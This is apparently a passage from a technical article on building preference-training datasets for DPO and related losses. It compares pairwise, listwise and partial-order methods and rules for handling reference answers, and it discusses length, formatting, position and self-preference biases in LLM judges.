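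*STAIF* (Hong, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the best-against-the-rest loss on instructions with many constraints. The winner followed every constraint, and the three losers came from prompting a model with altered instructions: one without half of the subjective constraints (such as tone), one without any of them, and one with their meanings reversed. Using three losers instead of one raised the share of IFBench prompts on which the model met every constraint from 34.0% to 38.4% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 31.6% to 35.0% for Tülu-3-8B. After a further stage of reinforcement learning, the advantage of three losers over one was 2 points for both models.

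Training with three losing responses beat training with one on all three benchmarks, though these are single runs. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss function, because three ordinary DPO pairs with the same winning response would also have shown the model three kinds of failure and might have done as well.

### Why 120 pairs are not 120 pieces of evidence

Pairs from the same prompt contain overlapping information. If the margin between candidates 1 and 2 is 0.5 and the margin between 2 and 3 is 0.7, the margin between 1 and 3 is 1.2. With 16 candidates, the 15 margins between consecutive candidates therefore determine the margins for all 120 pairs.

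A single mistake by the judge can also affect many pairs. If the judge ranks the worst of 16 candidates first, 15 of the 120 pairs are wrong, and all 15 have the same winner. Best-against-worst pairing would do no better on that prompt, since its only pair would be wrong. But the 15 errors don't cancel as independent errors might, so a developer who counts pairs will overestimate how much evidence the dataset contains. One pass through all the pairs also shows the model each response 15 times, which can lead to overfitting. And if pairs from one prompt end up in both the training and test sets, the test results will look better than they should.

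A middle-ranked response wins about as many pairs as it loses. The eighth of 16 wins eight and loses seven, so at the start of training the effects of those pairs on its probability nearly cancel. Liu, Sun and colleagues list conflicting supervision as one problem with splitting a ranking into pairs. The conflict is mild when the ranking is consistent, because some set of rewards satisfies every pair. But if the training code shuffles the pairs into different batches, one update raises the response's probability and the next lowers it, which adds noise and little useful signal.

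Ties cause a different problem because a listwise loss needs a strict order. A, B and D all scored 8, so a developer would have to order them arbitrarily. Four of the six possible orders put D, the wrong answer, above at least one correct answer. The developer could instead add up the probabilities of every order that the ties allow, but the number of orders grows quickly, from six for three tied responses to 40,320 for eight. *Mult-DPO* (2026), a method for recommender systems, treats the direct calculation as infeasible even for groups of moderate size.

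Pairwise verdicts can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, so that no ranking fits all three. If a judge is right with probability p on each pair and its errors are independent, a given set of three responses is circular with probability p(1 − p). This probability is 17% at the 78.5% accuracy that GPT-5 reached when Landesberg made it break its own ties. Eight candidates contain 56 sets of three, so about nine would be circular.

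Real judges may be more consistent than this. In the *TrustJudge* experiments, Llama-3.1-70B's judgments contradicted each other far less often than they would have if its errors were independent at that accuracy. Many errors probably come from shared biases. A judge that always prefers the longer answer never produces a circle, so a ranking can be consistent without being accurate.

Pointwise scores can't be circular, because numbers have an order. With pairwise verdicts, the developer can fit Bradley–Terry scores and rank the responses by them, or drop prompts whose verdicts contradict each other too often.

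### Keeping only the clear pairs

One remedy is to form every pair and then discard most of them. Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *DharmaOCR*, did this for models that transcribe images of Portuguese documents. They had five responses for each of 23,726 documents: one from each of four fine-tuned models, plus the reference transcription. A judge scored each response from 0 to 1,000 on four criteria, and they averaged the four scores. Ten pairs per document gave 237,260 candidate pairs, which they filtered by these rules:

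| Higher score in the pair | Minimum score gap | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 800 | Always discard | Neither response is a reliable target |
| 800 to 899 | 400 | A mediocre winner needs a much worse loser |
| 900 or more | 200 | The winner is good, but the difference must be clear |

After these rules and further quality checks, 49,170 pairs remained, or 21%. That is about two per document.

The rules remove close calls, but they also change which responses can be paired. A winner must score at least 800, and a loser must score at least 200 points less than the winner, so at most 800. A middle-ranked response therefore can't win one pair and lose another unless it scores exactly 800. This splits each document's responses into a good group and a bad group, with some responses in neither. With five responses, at most six of the ten pairs can normally pass.

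Cardoso and colleagues wanted to stop their models from repeating the same text until they hit the length limit, so they kept such outputs as losers. The failure rate fell for all five models they trained with DPO. For the model behind their smaller release, it fell from 1.61% to 0.20%, or from eight pages to one on a 496-page test. Transcription quality changed little for four of the models and fell from 0.819 to 0.793 for the fifth.

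These results support DPO on the filtered pairs, but they don't show whether filtering helped. Cardoso and colleagues compared the trained models with versions that had no DPO, not with models trained by DPO on all ten pairs or on one pair per document. The best evidence for filtering by score gap is still the experiment by Khaki and colleagues, which used 16 candidates per prompt.

### A listwise loss that allows for mistakes

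Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, keep the full ranking but assume that some of it is wrong. Their loss is

(1 − ρ) · (loss on the recorded ranking) + ρ · (loss on the worst-case ranking)

The worst-case ranking is the order with the highest loss under the current model. It always lists the responses from the lowest implicit reward to the highest, so there is no need to check every order. In the three-response example with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the recorded ranking has a loss of 0.72 and the worst case 3.72. With ρ = 0.05, the combined loss is 0.95 · 0.72 + 0.05 · 3.72 = 0.87.

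The extra term grows as the rewards spread apart, so it stops the model's probability for the ranking from approaching 1. With two responses, the loss is lowest at a margin of log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9.

They trained Qwen3 models on UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt, and checked how well the models' implicit rewards ranked held-out responses. They measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for the correct order, 0 on average for a random one and −1 for the reverse. They also corrupted the training rankings, either by swapping the two neighbours with the closest scores or by moving a lower-ranked response to the top.

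| Model and training rankings | DPO | Listwise | Robust listwise, ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, clean | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 |
| 8B, closest neighbours swapped in all | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 |
| 8B, wrong top response in 40% | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 |
| 8B, wrong top response in all | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 |
| 0.6B, clean | 0.298 | 0.288 | 0.276 |
| 0.6B, closest neighbours swapped in all | 0.261 | 0.244 | 0.262 |
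| 0.6B, wrong top response in 40% | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.251 |
| 0.6B, wrong top response in all | 0.036 | 0.119 | 0.154 |

For the larger model, the listwise loss beat DPO whether or not the rankings were corrupted. On clean rankings, it ordered about 68% of pairs correctly, compared with 66% for DPO. Qwen2.5-7B gained slightly more, from 0.333 to 0.390. The 0.6-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with the listwise loss on clean data, and the robust term helped only when the rankings contained errors.

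Reversing the closest pair in every ranking lowered the larger model's result by only 0.04. Ordering a true tie at random should do less harm, so inventing an order for one tie per list seems tolerable. A wrong response at the top is worse under the listwise loss, because the loss compares the top response with all the other candidates.

The evidence that listwise training helps a model write better responses is weaker than the evidence that it helps a model rank existing ones. Wu and colleagues also trained models on their own fresh samples, ranked by a 7-billion-parameter reward model, and used the same reward model to compare the trained models' answers with the starting model's. Without the robust term, the 8-billion-parameter model won 67.2% of these comparisons after training on two samples per prompt and 65.6% after training on rankings of four. With the robust term (ρ = 0.05), it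 won 69.5% and 71.9%. The pattern was the same when GPT-4 compared the trained model's answers with the dataset's preferred ones: the model won 25.0% and 23.8% without the robust term, and 27.7% and 28.9% with it.

Doubling the number of candidates brought no improvement without the robust term and only one or two points with it. The best ρ also differed between models, so a developer would have to tune it. A reward model that can pick the better of two responses may not be accurate enough to rank four.

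### Leaving some responses unranked

A strict ranking is also hard to justify when there are several criteria. Suppose we run three programs on three tests. Program 1 passes the first two, program 2 passes only the third, and program 3 passes only the first. Program 1 is clearly better than program 3 because it passes the same test and one more. Program 2 is neither better nor worse than the others, because it passes a test that they fail and fails a test that they pass.

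Yamashita and colleagues train on exactly these clear comparisons. Their method, POLPO, ranks one response above another only if it passes every check that the other passes and at least one more. It then adds up the Plackett–Luce probabilities of all the complete rankings that agree with those comparisons. In the example, three of the six possible rankings put program 1 above program 3, and their probabilities sum to

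e^(s_1) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_3)) = σ(s_1 − s_3)

This is the DPO probability for one pair, and program 2 no longer appears in it. The calculation stays manageable because it goes through subsets of the responses rather than every order, and eight responses have only 256 subsets.

With several comparisons, POLPO's loss differs from a sum of DPO losses. Suppose one program beats two others that aren't ranked against each other. POLPO then gives the same loss as comparing the best against the rest, with a probability of 1/3 at the start of training. Two separate DPO pairs would give 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4, as if the comparisons were independent. POLPO therefore avoids both inventing an order for the unranked programs and treating overlapping pairs as independent.

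They sampled eight fresh responses per prompt throughout training and compared several methods on the same checks. MBPP consists of short Python problems with three tests each, APPS of competition-style programming problems, and IFM5 of instructions with one to five checkable constraints. The table shows how often the model's answer passed every check:

| Training | MBPP, 0.6B model | MBPP, 4B model | APPS, 1.5B model | IFM5, 4B model |
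|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 62.4% | 20.5% | 27.1% |
| GRPO, rewarding the share of checks passed | 42.5% | 66.6% | 23.3% | 57.1% |
| DPO on every clear pair | 39.7% | 66.3% | 21.7% | 61.0% |
| GraphDPO | 41.3% | 65.9% | 21.8% | 59.6% |
| POLPO | 44.7% | 67.9% | 25.9% | 61.3% |

When both methods used the same clear comparisons, POLPO beat DPO by 5.0 points for the smallest model, by 1.7 for the 4-billion-parameter model on MBPP and by 4.2 on APPS, which had only one training run. On IFM5 the difference was 0.3 points, too small to matter. The gains on code therefore come from modelling the comparisons jointly.

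GraphDPO also leaves tied responses unranked. It gives each response its own best-against-the-rest loss, where the rest are the responses ranked strictly below it. Liu, Sun and colleagues report that GraphDPO beat pairwise DPO and listwise losses on mathematics and coding. In Yamashita and colleagues' tests, it did better than pairwise DPO on two of the four measures and worse on the other two, so its advantage may depend on the setup.

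POLPO also did better than the same loss with programs ranked by how many tests they passed, which gave 42.0% and 67.4% on MBPP. Counting passed tests can mislead, as a toy task with 60 tests shows. The program had to print one word for multiples of 3, another for multiples of 11 and a third for multiples of both, and 33 was the only test input in the last group. A program that handles 33 correctly but makes a few other mistakes passes fewer tests than one that is wrong only on 33. After 153,600 sampled programs, GRPO with a reward for the share of tests passed had an average pass rate of 98%, but its programs handled 33 correctly only 0.03% of the time, compared with 99% for POLPO.

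The method gives the model nothing to learn from if no response is clearly better than another, which can happen when each fails a different test. It also gives no criterion priority over the others. Using correctness and the judge's score as two criteria for the six candidates would rank 13 of the 15 pairs, including A and B over D, and leave only A with B and C with D unranked. But the verifier's results already place C above D, so ranking by correctness first is better there. Partial orders suit criteria that should not override one another, such as separate unit tests.

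### When a full ranking is worth paying for

With four candidates, the listwise loss has helped 7- and 8-billion-parameter models learn UltraFeedback's existing rankings, but it did not reliably improve their own answers when a reward model did the ranking. With eight, the clearest gains came on code, where a test suite takes little compute to run and its results are reliable. None of these experiments had a language model compare every pair among eight or 16 candidates, so they don't show that making 28 or 120 judge calls per prompt is worthwhile. In Landesberg's small tests with four candidates, full pairwise judging was worse than pointwise scoring at choosing the best response.

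The 120 judge calls needed to compare every pair of 16 candidates for one prompt could instead give pointwise scores to all the candidates for seven such prompts. The effort spent on extra training pairs could likewise go to sampling new responses, since Pang and colleagues gained more from a new round of samples than from doubling the number of pairs.

A developer who already has pointwise scores can try ranking the responses without any further judging. A sensible first test is to train on a few pairs per prompt with large score gaps and compare the result with best-against-worst pairing at the same number of training steps. A listwise loss is worth trying next if the judge orders the middle candidates with accuracy well above chance.

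## What happens when one reference answer is part of the comparison?

Many teams add a reference answer to the candidates for each prompt. The reference is often better than anything the model would write, so teams are tempted to make it the preferred answer. They then have to decide what to do when another candidate looks better.

Three rules are common. The simplest makes the reference the preferred answer in every pair, which requires no judge. A more cautious rule makes it the preferred answer only over candidates that the judge scores lower, and drops the other comparisons. The third ranks it along with the candidates, so it can also be the rejected answer.

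Suppose we add a correct reference answer, R, to the six-candidate example, and the judge scores it 7:

| Rule | R beats | R loses to | Pairs in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| R always wins | A, B, C, D, E, F | none | 6 |
| R wins only where the judge agrees | C, E, F | none | 3 |
| R is ranked with the candidates | C, E, F | A, B, D | 18 |

Under the first rule, A and B lose to R, although both are correct and the judge scored them above it. The first rule is also the only one of the three under which D, the convincing wrong answer, ever loses. Under the third rule, seven responses make 21 pairs, three of them tied. D beats a correct answer (C or R) in two of the other 18.

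### When the reference answer always wins

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) uses the first rule. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) started from a version of Mistral 7B already fine-tuned on UltraChat, a set of dialogues generated with OpenAI models. In each round, the model wrote new responses to 50,000 UltraChat prompts, and each response was paired as the loser against the dataset's answer. They trained the model on these pairs with the DPO loss, using the previous round's model as the reference policy.

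The average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 63.2 in four rounds. The first round added 2.7 points, the second 1.3, and the last two about 1 point together. After two rounds, the model scored higher than one trained with DPO on 62,000 pairs that GPT-4 had judged. Two more epochs of ordinary fine-tuning on the dataset gained less than 1 point, so using the model's own responses as losers improved scores more than imitation alone.

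The shrinking gains fit the theory. If a round of training reached the lowest possible loss, the new model would satisfy

π_new(y) ∝ π_old(y) · (p(y)/π_old(y))^(1/β)

where p(y) is the probability of y among the reference answers. This is the formula for the lowest-loss policy given earlier, with the old model supplying the losers. Once the model writes each response as often as it occurs among the reference answers, every ratio is 1 and there is nothing left to learn. Chen, Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of answers therefore limits how good the model can become.

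With β = 1, π_old cancels and a single round would reproduce the reference answers' distribution exactly. Pan and colleagues use this case to argue that DPO is unlikely to produce responses much better than its winners. But β is usually much smaller, and the formula then moves the model past the reference distribution. Suppose 60% of the reference answers use one method and 40% use another, while the model uses the first method 40% of the time. With β = 1, the model would move to 60%. With β = 0.1, the ratio is raised to the tenth power and the model would use the first method more than 99.9% of the time. Real training stops long before that point, so the reference answers tend to limit the model but don't set an exact ceiling.

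The more practical problem is that the rule mislabels a pair when the model's response is better than the reference answer, which trains the model against the better response. These mistakes become more common as the model improves. Because they all favour the reference answer, adding more data of the same kind doesn't average them out.

### Direct Nash Optimization

Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, compared all three rules. Their method, DNO, aims in theory for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons with any other policy, a goal that makes sense even when preferences are circular. The practical version is repeated DPO with a particular way of building pairs. In each round, they did the following:

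1. They sampled five responses to each prompt from the current model and added a reference answer from GPT-4-Turbo.
2. They showed all six responses to GPT-4-Turbo together, and it scored each from 0 to 6.
3. They accepted any response that scored 5 or 6 as a winner.
4. They paired each winner with every response that scored at least 2 points lower. If the winner came from the model in training, a gap of 1 was enough.
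5. They added some pairs from earlier rounds, up to 30% of the previous round's and 15% of those from the round before.
6. They trained for one epoch with the DPO loss, using the current model as the reference policy.

Suppose the five samples score 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2, and the reference answer scores 5. The top sample beats all five other responses, the second-best sample beats the three below it, and the reference answer beats only the samples that scored 3 and 2. This gives ten pairs, of which the reference answer wins two and loses one.

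The minimum gap helps bring the DPO loss closer to DNO's theory. DNO defines a response's reward as its win rate against the current model's own responses. If one response wins 90% of the time and another 10%, their rewards differ by 0.8, and the first has a target of σ(0.8), or 0.69, under the theory. The DPO loss in effect uses a target of 1. Rosset and colleagues rescale the rewards and keep only pairs with clear gaps to bring the two targets closer.

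They trained a 7-billion-parameter model for three rounds on UltraFeedback prompts, using a different third of the prompts each time:

| Rule | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 10.8% | 7.0% | 6.88 |
| Reference answer always wins | 16.2% | 16.1% | 7.55 |
| Wins only where the judge agrees | 21.6% | 19.2% | 7.46 |
| Ranked with the candidates | 22.6% | 25.0% | 7.48 |

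Always preferring the reference answer did worst on AlpacaEval. It also lowered GSM8K accuracy from 63.5% to 44.8%, while the full rule lowered it to 54.2%. In the SPIN paper, GSM8K accuracy rose by more than 10 points in the first round, but with a different starting model and different reference answers. On AlpacaEval, the full rule beat the rule based on judge-confirmed wins by 5.8 points in raw win rate, but by only 1 point after the length correction. MT-Bench scores were about the same under all three rules.

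The rule that keeps only judge-confirmed wins also runs short of data. It produced 42,400 new pairs in the first round and 9,900 in the third, because fewer candidates scored well below the reference answer. Under the full rule, the model's own responses were 50% of the winners in the first round and 86% in the third.

In a larger run, with about ten times as many prompts and six rounds, the length-controlled win rate reached 33%.

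### The re-implementation

Tsai, Nanda and colleagues published an independent re-implementation in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (November 2026), with experiments they had run in 2024. GPT-4o wrote the reference answers and scored the responses. The researchers allowed the smaller gap of 1 only when a candidate beat the reference answer, not another candidate. In the earlier example, this would leave eight pairs instead of ten.

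Three rounds raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3%, and that of Mistral 7B Instruct from 6.8% to 18.4%. The answers also grew longer, by about 70% for Llama and more than fivefold for Mistral. In a separate set of Llama runs, they changed one part of the method at a time:

| Pairs used | Length-controlled, against GPT-4o | Raw, against GPT-4o | Raw, against an older GPT-4 | Average length in characters |
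|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 31.71% | 35.51% | 62.19% | 2,237 |
| Full rule | 43.90% | 41.77% | 64.21% | 5,324 |
| Judge-confirmed wins only | 37.98% | 38.62% | 60.51% | 4,802 |
| Reference answer always wins | 35.17% | 41.99% | 66.81% | 3,207 |
| No reference answer | 36.97% | 40.91% | 66.15% | 2,648 |

With length control, the three rules rank in the same order as in the original paper. In the raw results against GPT-4o, the full rule was level with the rule under which the reference answer always wins, and against the older GPT-4 it did worse.

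Most of the full rule's lead therefore comes from the length correction. This correction should normally lower the win rate of a model that writes long answers, but here it raised the result for the full rule, which had the longest answers, by 2 points. It lowered the results for the two variants with the shortest answers by 4 and 7 points. Tsai and colleagues note that they have not validated the correction for answers this long.

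The differences between rules are also no larger than the differences between runs of the same rule. The full rule had a raw win rate of 41.8% in this set of runs and 48.3% in the main run. With the same minimum gap but separate training scripts, the full rule had a length-controlled win rate of 37.7%, about the same as the rate for judge-confirmed wins in the table.

Removing the pairs from earlier rounds lowered the length-controlled win rate from 44.9% to 35.0% and the raw win rate from 45.1% to 41.6%, compared with a run from the same starting point. Tsai and colleagues suggest that a model returns to old mistakes when it no longer sees the pairs that discouraged them. They did not look at the responses to check this.

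### How wide a gap, and how many samples?

Another set of runs varied the minimum score gap:

| Minimum gap | Pairs | Average score of losers | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 3.70 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 3.39 | 37.7% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 2.01 | 39.0% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 1.42 | 37.4% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 0.92 | 38.1% |

The win rate moved by only 2.4 points, although the number of pairs fell by a factor of 80. The 1,815 pairs give fewer than 60 training steps at a batch size of 32. Pairs with wide gaps might each contribute much more to training, or dataset size might barely matter for this benchmark.

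The runs that varied the number of samples per prompt support the second explanation. With a gap of 2 in every run, one sample plus the reference answer gave 6,733 pairs and a win rate of 44.9%, while five samples gave 68,524 pairs and a win rate of 43.9%. So one or two samples per prompt may be enough when a reference answer is available.

Neither set of runs tested training without a minimum score gap. Rosset and colleagues compared training with and without one, using a single epoch of DPO on UltraFeedback's existing pairs. Training on only the 42,000 pairs with a gap of at least 1 point out of 10 gave a raw win rate of 11.6%, compared with 9.6% for all 63,000 pairs.

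### When the model catches up

The re-implementation also tracked where the winners came from. The table gives the share of winners that the model itself wrote, and how often the reference answer won the pairs that included it:

| Round | Llama: winners from the model | Llama: reference answer wins | Mistral: winners from the model | Mistral: reference answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.8% | 91% | 33.5% | 95% |
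| 2 | 66.4% | 53% | 59.8% | 79% |
| 3 | 71.7% | 44% | 77.0% | 71% |

A fixed reference answer can become a less reliable winner in later rounds. In the first round, always choosing it would have contradicted the judge on fewer than one in ten of these pairs. By the third round, it would have done so on more than half of them for Llama and 29% for Mistral.

These figures exaggerate how far the models caught up. A candidate needed a gap of only 1 to beat the reference answer, while the reference answer needed a gap of 2 to beat a candidate. Each prompt also had five candidates but only one reference answer. In the final test, the trained Llama model came close to matching GPT-4o, winning 388 comparisons, losing 416 and tying one.

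A more serious limitation is that GPT-4o wrote the reference answers, scored the candidates, judged the final test and was one of the two opponents in it. Some of the gain may come from the model writing more like GPT-4o rather than writing better. When Llama 3.1 70B scored the candidates instead, the length-controlled win rate rose to 40.1%, a gain 62% as large as the original, but GPT-4o was still the final judge. GPT-4o also always saw the reference answer last when scoring, so any position preference would have affected that answer in the same way every time. Each result comes from a single run.

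### Why outside answers help some models more

A weak model's candidates may all be poor, in which case ranking them tells the model little about what a good response looks like. An answer from elsewhere can fill that gap. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM*, tested this by running two rounds of DPO with either outside responses from UltraFeedback or the model's own samples. The same small preference model labelled both kinds. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

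| Source of the pairs | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 24.6% | 8.1% |
| One round, outside | 27.7% | 20.8% |
| One round, own | 34.0% | 13.7% |
| Outside, then outside | 27.8% | 23.8% |
| Outside, then own | 40.6% | 33.3% |
| Own, then own | 44.5% | about 19% |

The stronger model did better with its own samples from the start. Zephyr, which had been fine-tuned but had no preference training, needed outside responses first and then gained much more from its own. Sun and colleagues describe two stages, in which a model benefits first from varied responses and later from high-quality ones.

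This may help explain why SPIN worked, because Chen, Deng and colleagues started from the same fine-tuned Zephyr model. It also suggests that the rule would have helped a stronger model less. The evidence is indirect, though, since both responses in Sun and colleagues' outside pairs came from other models. A third model, the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2, stayed between 4% and 7% whatever the source, so its results offer little support either way.

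### Learning the other model's style

If every winner comes from one model and every loser from another, the model being trained can fit all the pairs by learning to tell the two sources apart. Both rules under which the reference answer never loses produce data like this. Having the judge confirm each win makes the labels more accurate, but the source still predicts the winner perfectly.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, measured the effect on safety. They trained six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on pairs for the same 10,000 safety-related prompts, then tested how often harmful requests got a fully harmful response. The averages across the six models are:

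| Winner and loser | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o's answer over the model's own | 54% |
| A larger open model's answer over the model's own | 55% |
| Best over worst from 11 models, chosen by a reward model | 22% |
| Best over worst of the model's own, chosen by a reward model | 14% |

With GPT-4o's answers as winners, the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps. After that, the pairs had almost no weight in the gradient. A linear classifier could separate these winners from the losers almost perfectly. When both answers in each pair came from the model being trained, the winners and losers overlapped more, and the loss fell slowly.

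It isn't clear which features revealed the source. In a similar dataset with human-chosen winners, attacks on one model succeeded 51% of the time. The rate was 49% with average lengths matched, 60% with formatting cleaned up, and 53% with the relevance of the two responses matched. None of these changes fixed the problem, so a developer can't assume that a length limit will.

Scores on general benchmarks barely differed between the datasets, so a team that checked only those would have missed the harm. Pairs from the mixed pool of 11 models did much better than pairs in which GPT-4o's answer always won, which supports allowing outside answers to be rejected. Pairs built from the model's own responses did better still, so for safety training the best choice may be to leave the reference answer out.

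### Using the reference answer as a yardstick

A reference answer R can also help choose pairs without appearing in any of them. The judge compares each candidate with R, and the developer pairs each candidate that beats R with each one that loses to it. If k of n candidates beat R and the rest lose, this gives k(n − k) pairs.

In the running example, A, B and D beat R while C, E and F lose to it, so R separates nine of the 15 pairs of candidates. R would have separated no pairs if it had scored 9, because every candidate would have lost to it, and only five if it had scored 4, because only F would have lost. A reference answer that scores near the middle is therefore the most useful, although D is still preferred to C in one of the nine pairs here.

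Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, studied this choice when ranking models. They had five judges compare answers from every pair of 22 models on 750 prompts, and released about 900,000 judgments. They then checked how well comparing every model with just one of the 22 recovered the full ranking.

With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best source of reference answers was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model. The ranking based on its answers had a Kendall's τ of 0.957 with the full ranking. The worst source was OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set, at 0.818, and the weakest models also did poorly. The choice of source mattered about as much as the choice of judge. When the rankings were compared with human votes, changing the source changed τ by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge, and changing the judge changed it by 0.18.

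On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those comparisons gave no information about how the others ranked. Across all prompts, any two models being compared received different verdicts 45% of the time against o3 and 61% of the time against o3 Mini. If the judge could only say "better" or "worse", even a reference answer in the exact middle of the ranking would separate only about half of the pairs in a large group. Here the judge could also declare a tie or call a win slight or clear, which separates more pairs.

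The same logic applies to candidates, but the effect may differ in size. A ranking of models averages over hundreds of prompts, so individual errors partly cancel. Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimate that detecting that one model wins 55% of decisive comparisons takes 617 such comparisons, or 1,372 prompts when o3 is the reference. Pair construction has to get each prompt right with only a few comparisons. The method also assumes that if A beats the reference answer R and R beats C, then A beats C. Don-Yehiya and colleagues accept that judges often violate this assumption on single prompts and rely on it only on average.

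Candidates from one model are also closer in quality than answers from 22 different models. A frontier model's answer would probably beat all of a small model's candidates on most prompts, so the comparison wouldn't show which candidates are better. A better reference is an extra sample from the model itself, or from a recent copy, because its quality will usually fall somewhere among the candidates'. DNO similarly defines reward as the win rate against the model's own responses. The reference also has to improve along with the model.

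An answer that works well as a yardstick for comparing candidates is therefore usually a poor winner in a preference pair, and vice versa. A developer who wants both should use two different answers. None of these studies trained a model on pairs chosen with a yardstick, so the method still needs to be tested against pointwise scoring, which takes the same number of judge calls. With three or fewer candidates, a yardstick saves no calls, because comparing every pair takes no more calls than comparing each candidate with R.

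### Which rule to use

Making the reference answer win every time is reasonable when the model's responses are much worse and there is no judge. People can check whether the responses are still much worse by comparing them with the reference answers on a small sample of prompts before each round. If they often prefer the model's responses, the rule should change.

Keeping only the pairs where the judge confirms that the reference wins makes sense when the judge reliably spots poor candidates but can't tell which of two good answers is better. It works best for the first round or two, because fewer pairs qualify as the model improves and every preferred answer still comes from the reference's author.

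Ranking the reference answer alongside the candidates is the best starting point when the judge can compare answers written in different styles. The developer should vary the order of responses from prompt to prompt and watch how long the trained model's answers become. Once the reference answers win few of their pairs, paying for new reference answers brings little benefit. A model that already writes good responses may not need any.

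If a verifier is available, it should determine when the reference answer wins. In the example, R would beat the wrong answers D, E and F, and the developer would leave out R's pairs with A, B and C. This gives only three pairs, but D loses in one of them, whereas it never loses under either rule that relies on the judge.

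## How do the judge's mistakes enter the pairs, and how can a dataset be checked?

A judge that is usually right can still produce a poor dataset, because most pairing rules pick candidates with extreme scores. A score may be extreme because the answer is unusually good or bad, or because the judge made a large mistake.

Suppose each score is the sum of the answer's true quality and the judge's error, and both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 16 scores is then about 2.5 points above average. On average, half of that lead comes from the judge's error, so the answer is only about 1.25 points better than average. The lowest score is too low by the same amount. A best-against-worst pair therefore has an average score gap of about 5 but an average gap in true quality of only about 2.5.

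Errors like these exaggerate the score gap but rarely reverse a best-against-worst pair. In this example, the judge misorders a random pair 25% of the time and a best-against-worst pair less than 2% of the time. Rare but large mistakes do more damage. Suppose the judge is accurate except that it scores 2% of candidates, all bad answers, above everything else. One of them becomes the winner in 10% of prompts with five candidates, 28% with 16 and 73% with 64. Requiring a minimum score gap doesn't remove these pairs, because the mistaken top score makes the gap wide. Such mistakes may partly explain why best-against-worst pairing got worse with hundreds of samples in Xiao and colleagues' tests.

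In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) describe an extreme case from engine design. An autoencoder with no bounds on its output produced designs that a learned critic rated as feasible with a probability of 0.9999, but only 1.8% of them were feasible.

### Errors that all point the same way

Random errors partly cancel over thousands of pairs. But if a judge consistently favours some irrelevant feature, that preference appears throughout the dataset and DPO learns it.

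Length is the best-known example. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 news articles. The longer summary won about 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. When they held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the slightly longer one won 57%. The longer summaries may also have contained more useful information, so the 74% may not all be bias.

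Judges differ in whether they prefer long answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had judges choose between answers and padded versions nearly three times as long. Llama 3.3 70B chose the long version more often than the short one by 44 percentage points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 40. GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the short version by 12 points.

Formatting had a larger effect than length. Four of Soumik's five judges favoured markdown with headings and lists over plain prose with the same content, by 40 to 76 points. Two people who compared 30 of these pairs chose markdown only 57% of the time. A model trained on pairs with balanced lengths could therefore still learn to overuse headings and lists.

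Correcting one bias can also introduce another. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that several recent reward models, trained on data curated to remove a preference for long answers, penalise length and can score a short wrong answer above a correct one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work in which balancing lengths in the data weakened the link between reward and length, but lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer.

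The position bias described earlier can be large. When Zarei and colleagues swapped two summaries and required a choice, judges changed their winner on 24% to 53% of pairs. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found a rate of 55.4% across four open-weight judges. Random error can't explain a rate above 50%, because if a judge picks A with probability p in either order, two independent verdicts conflict with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. Soumik found almost no position bias, but that test used identical answers and allowed ties, so a judge could easily call a tie instead of choosing by position.

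Zarei and colleagues allowed the judge to give an "equal" verdict and had it assess each criterion before choosing, which reduced disagreements between its verdicts on the two answer orders by 44% to 65%. The pairs whose winner changed with the order were hardly more alike than the others, so a developer can't find them by measuring text similarity and has to run the judge on both orders.

### A judge's preference for its own model's answers

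In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from clinicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model wrote them. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did, with gaps ranging from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places, so length mattered about as much as authorship.

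Some apparent self-preference is confusion about which answer is better. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) looked at questions where the judge often preferred its own answer even though it was worse than its competitor's. When they substituted another model's equally poor answer, the judge chose that one nearly as often. Such confusion accounted for about 90% of the self-preference they measured when they reproduced four earlier studies.

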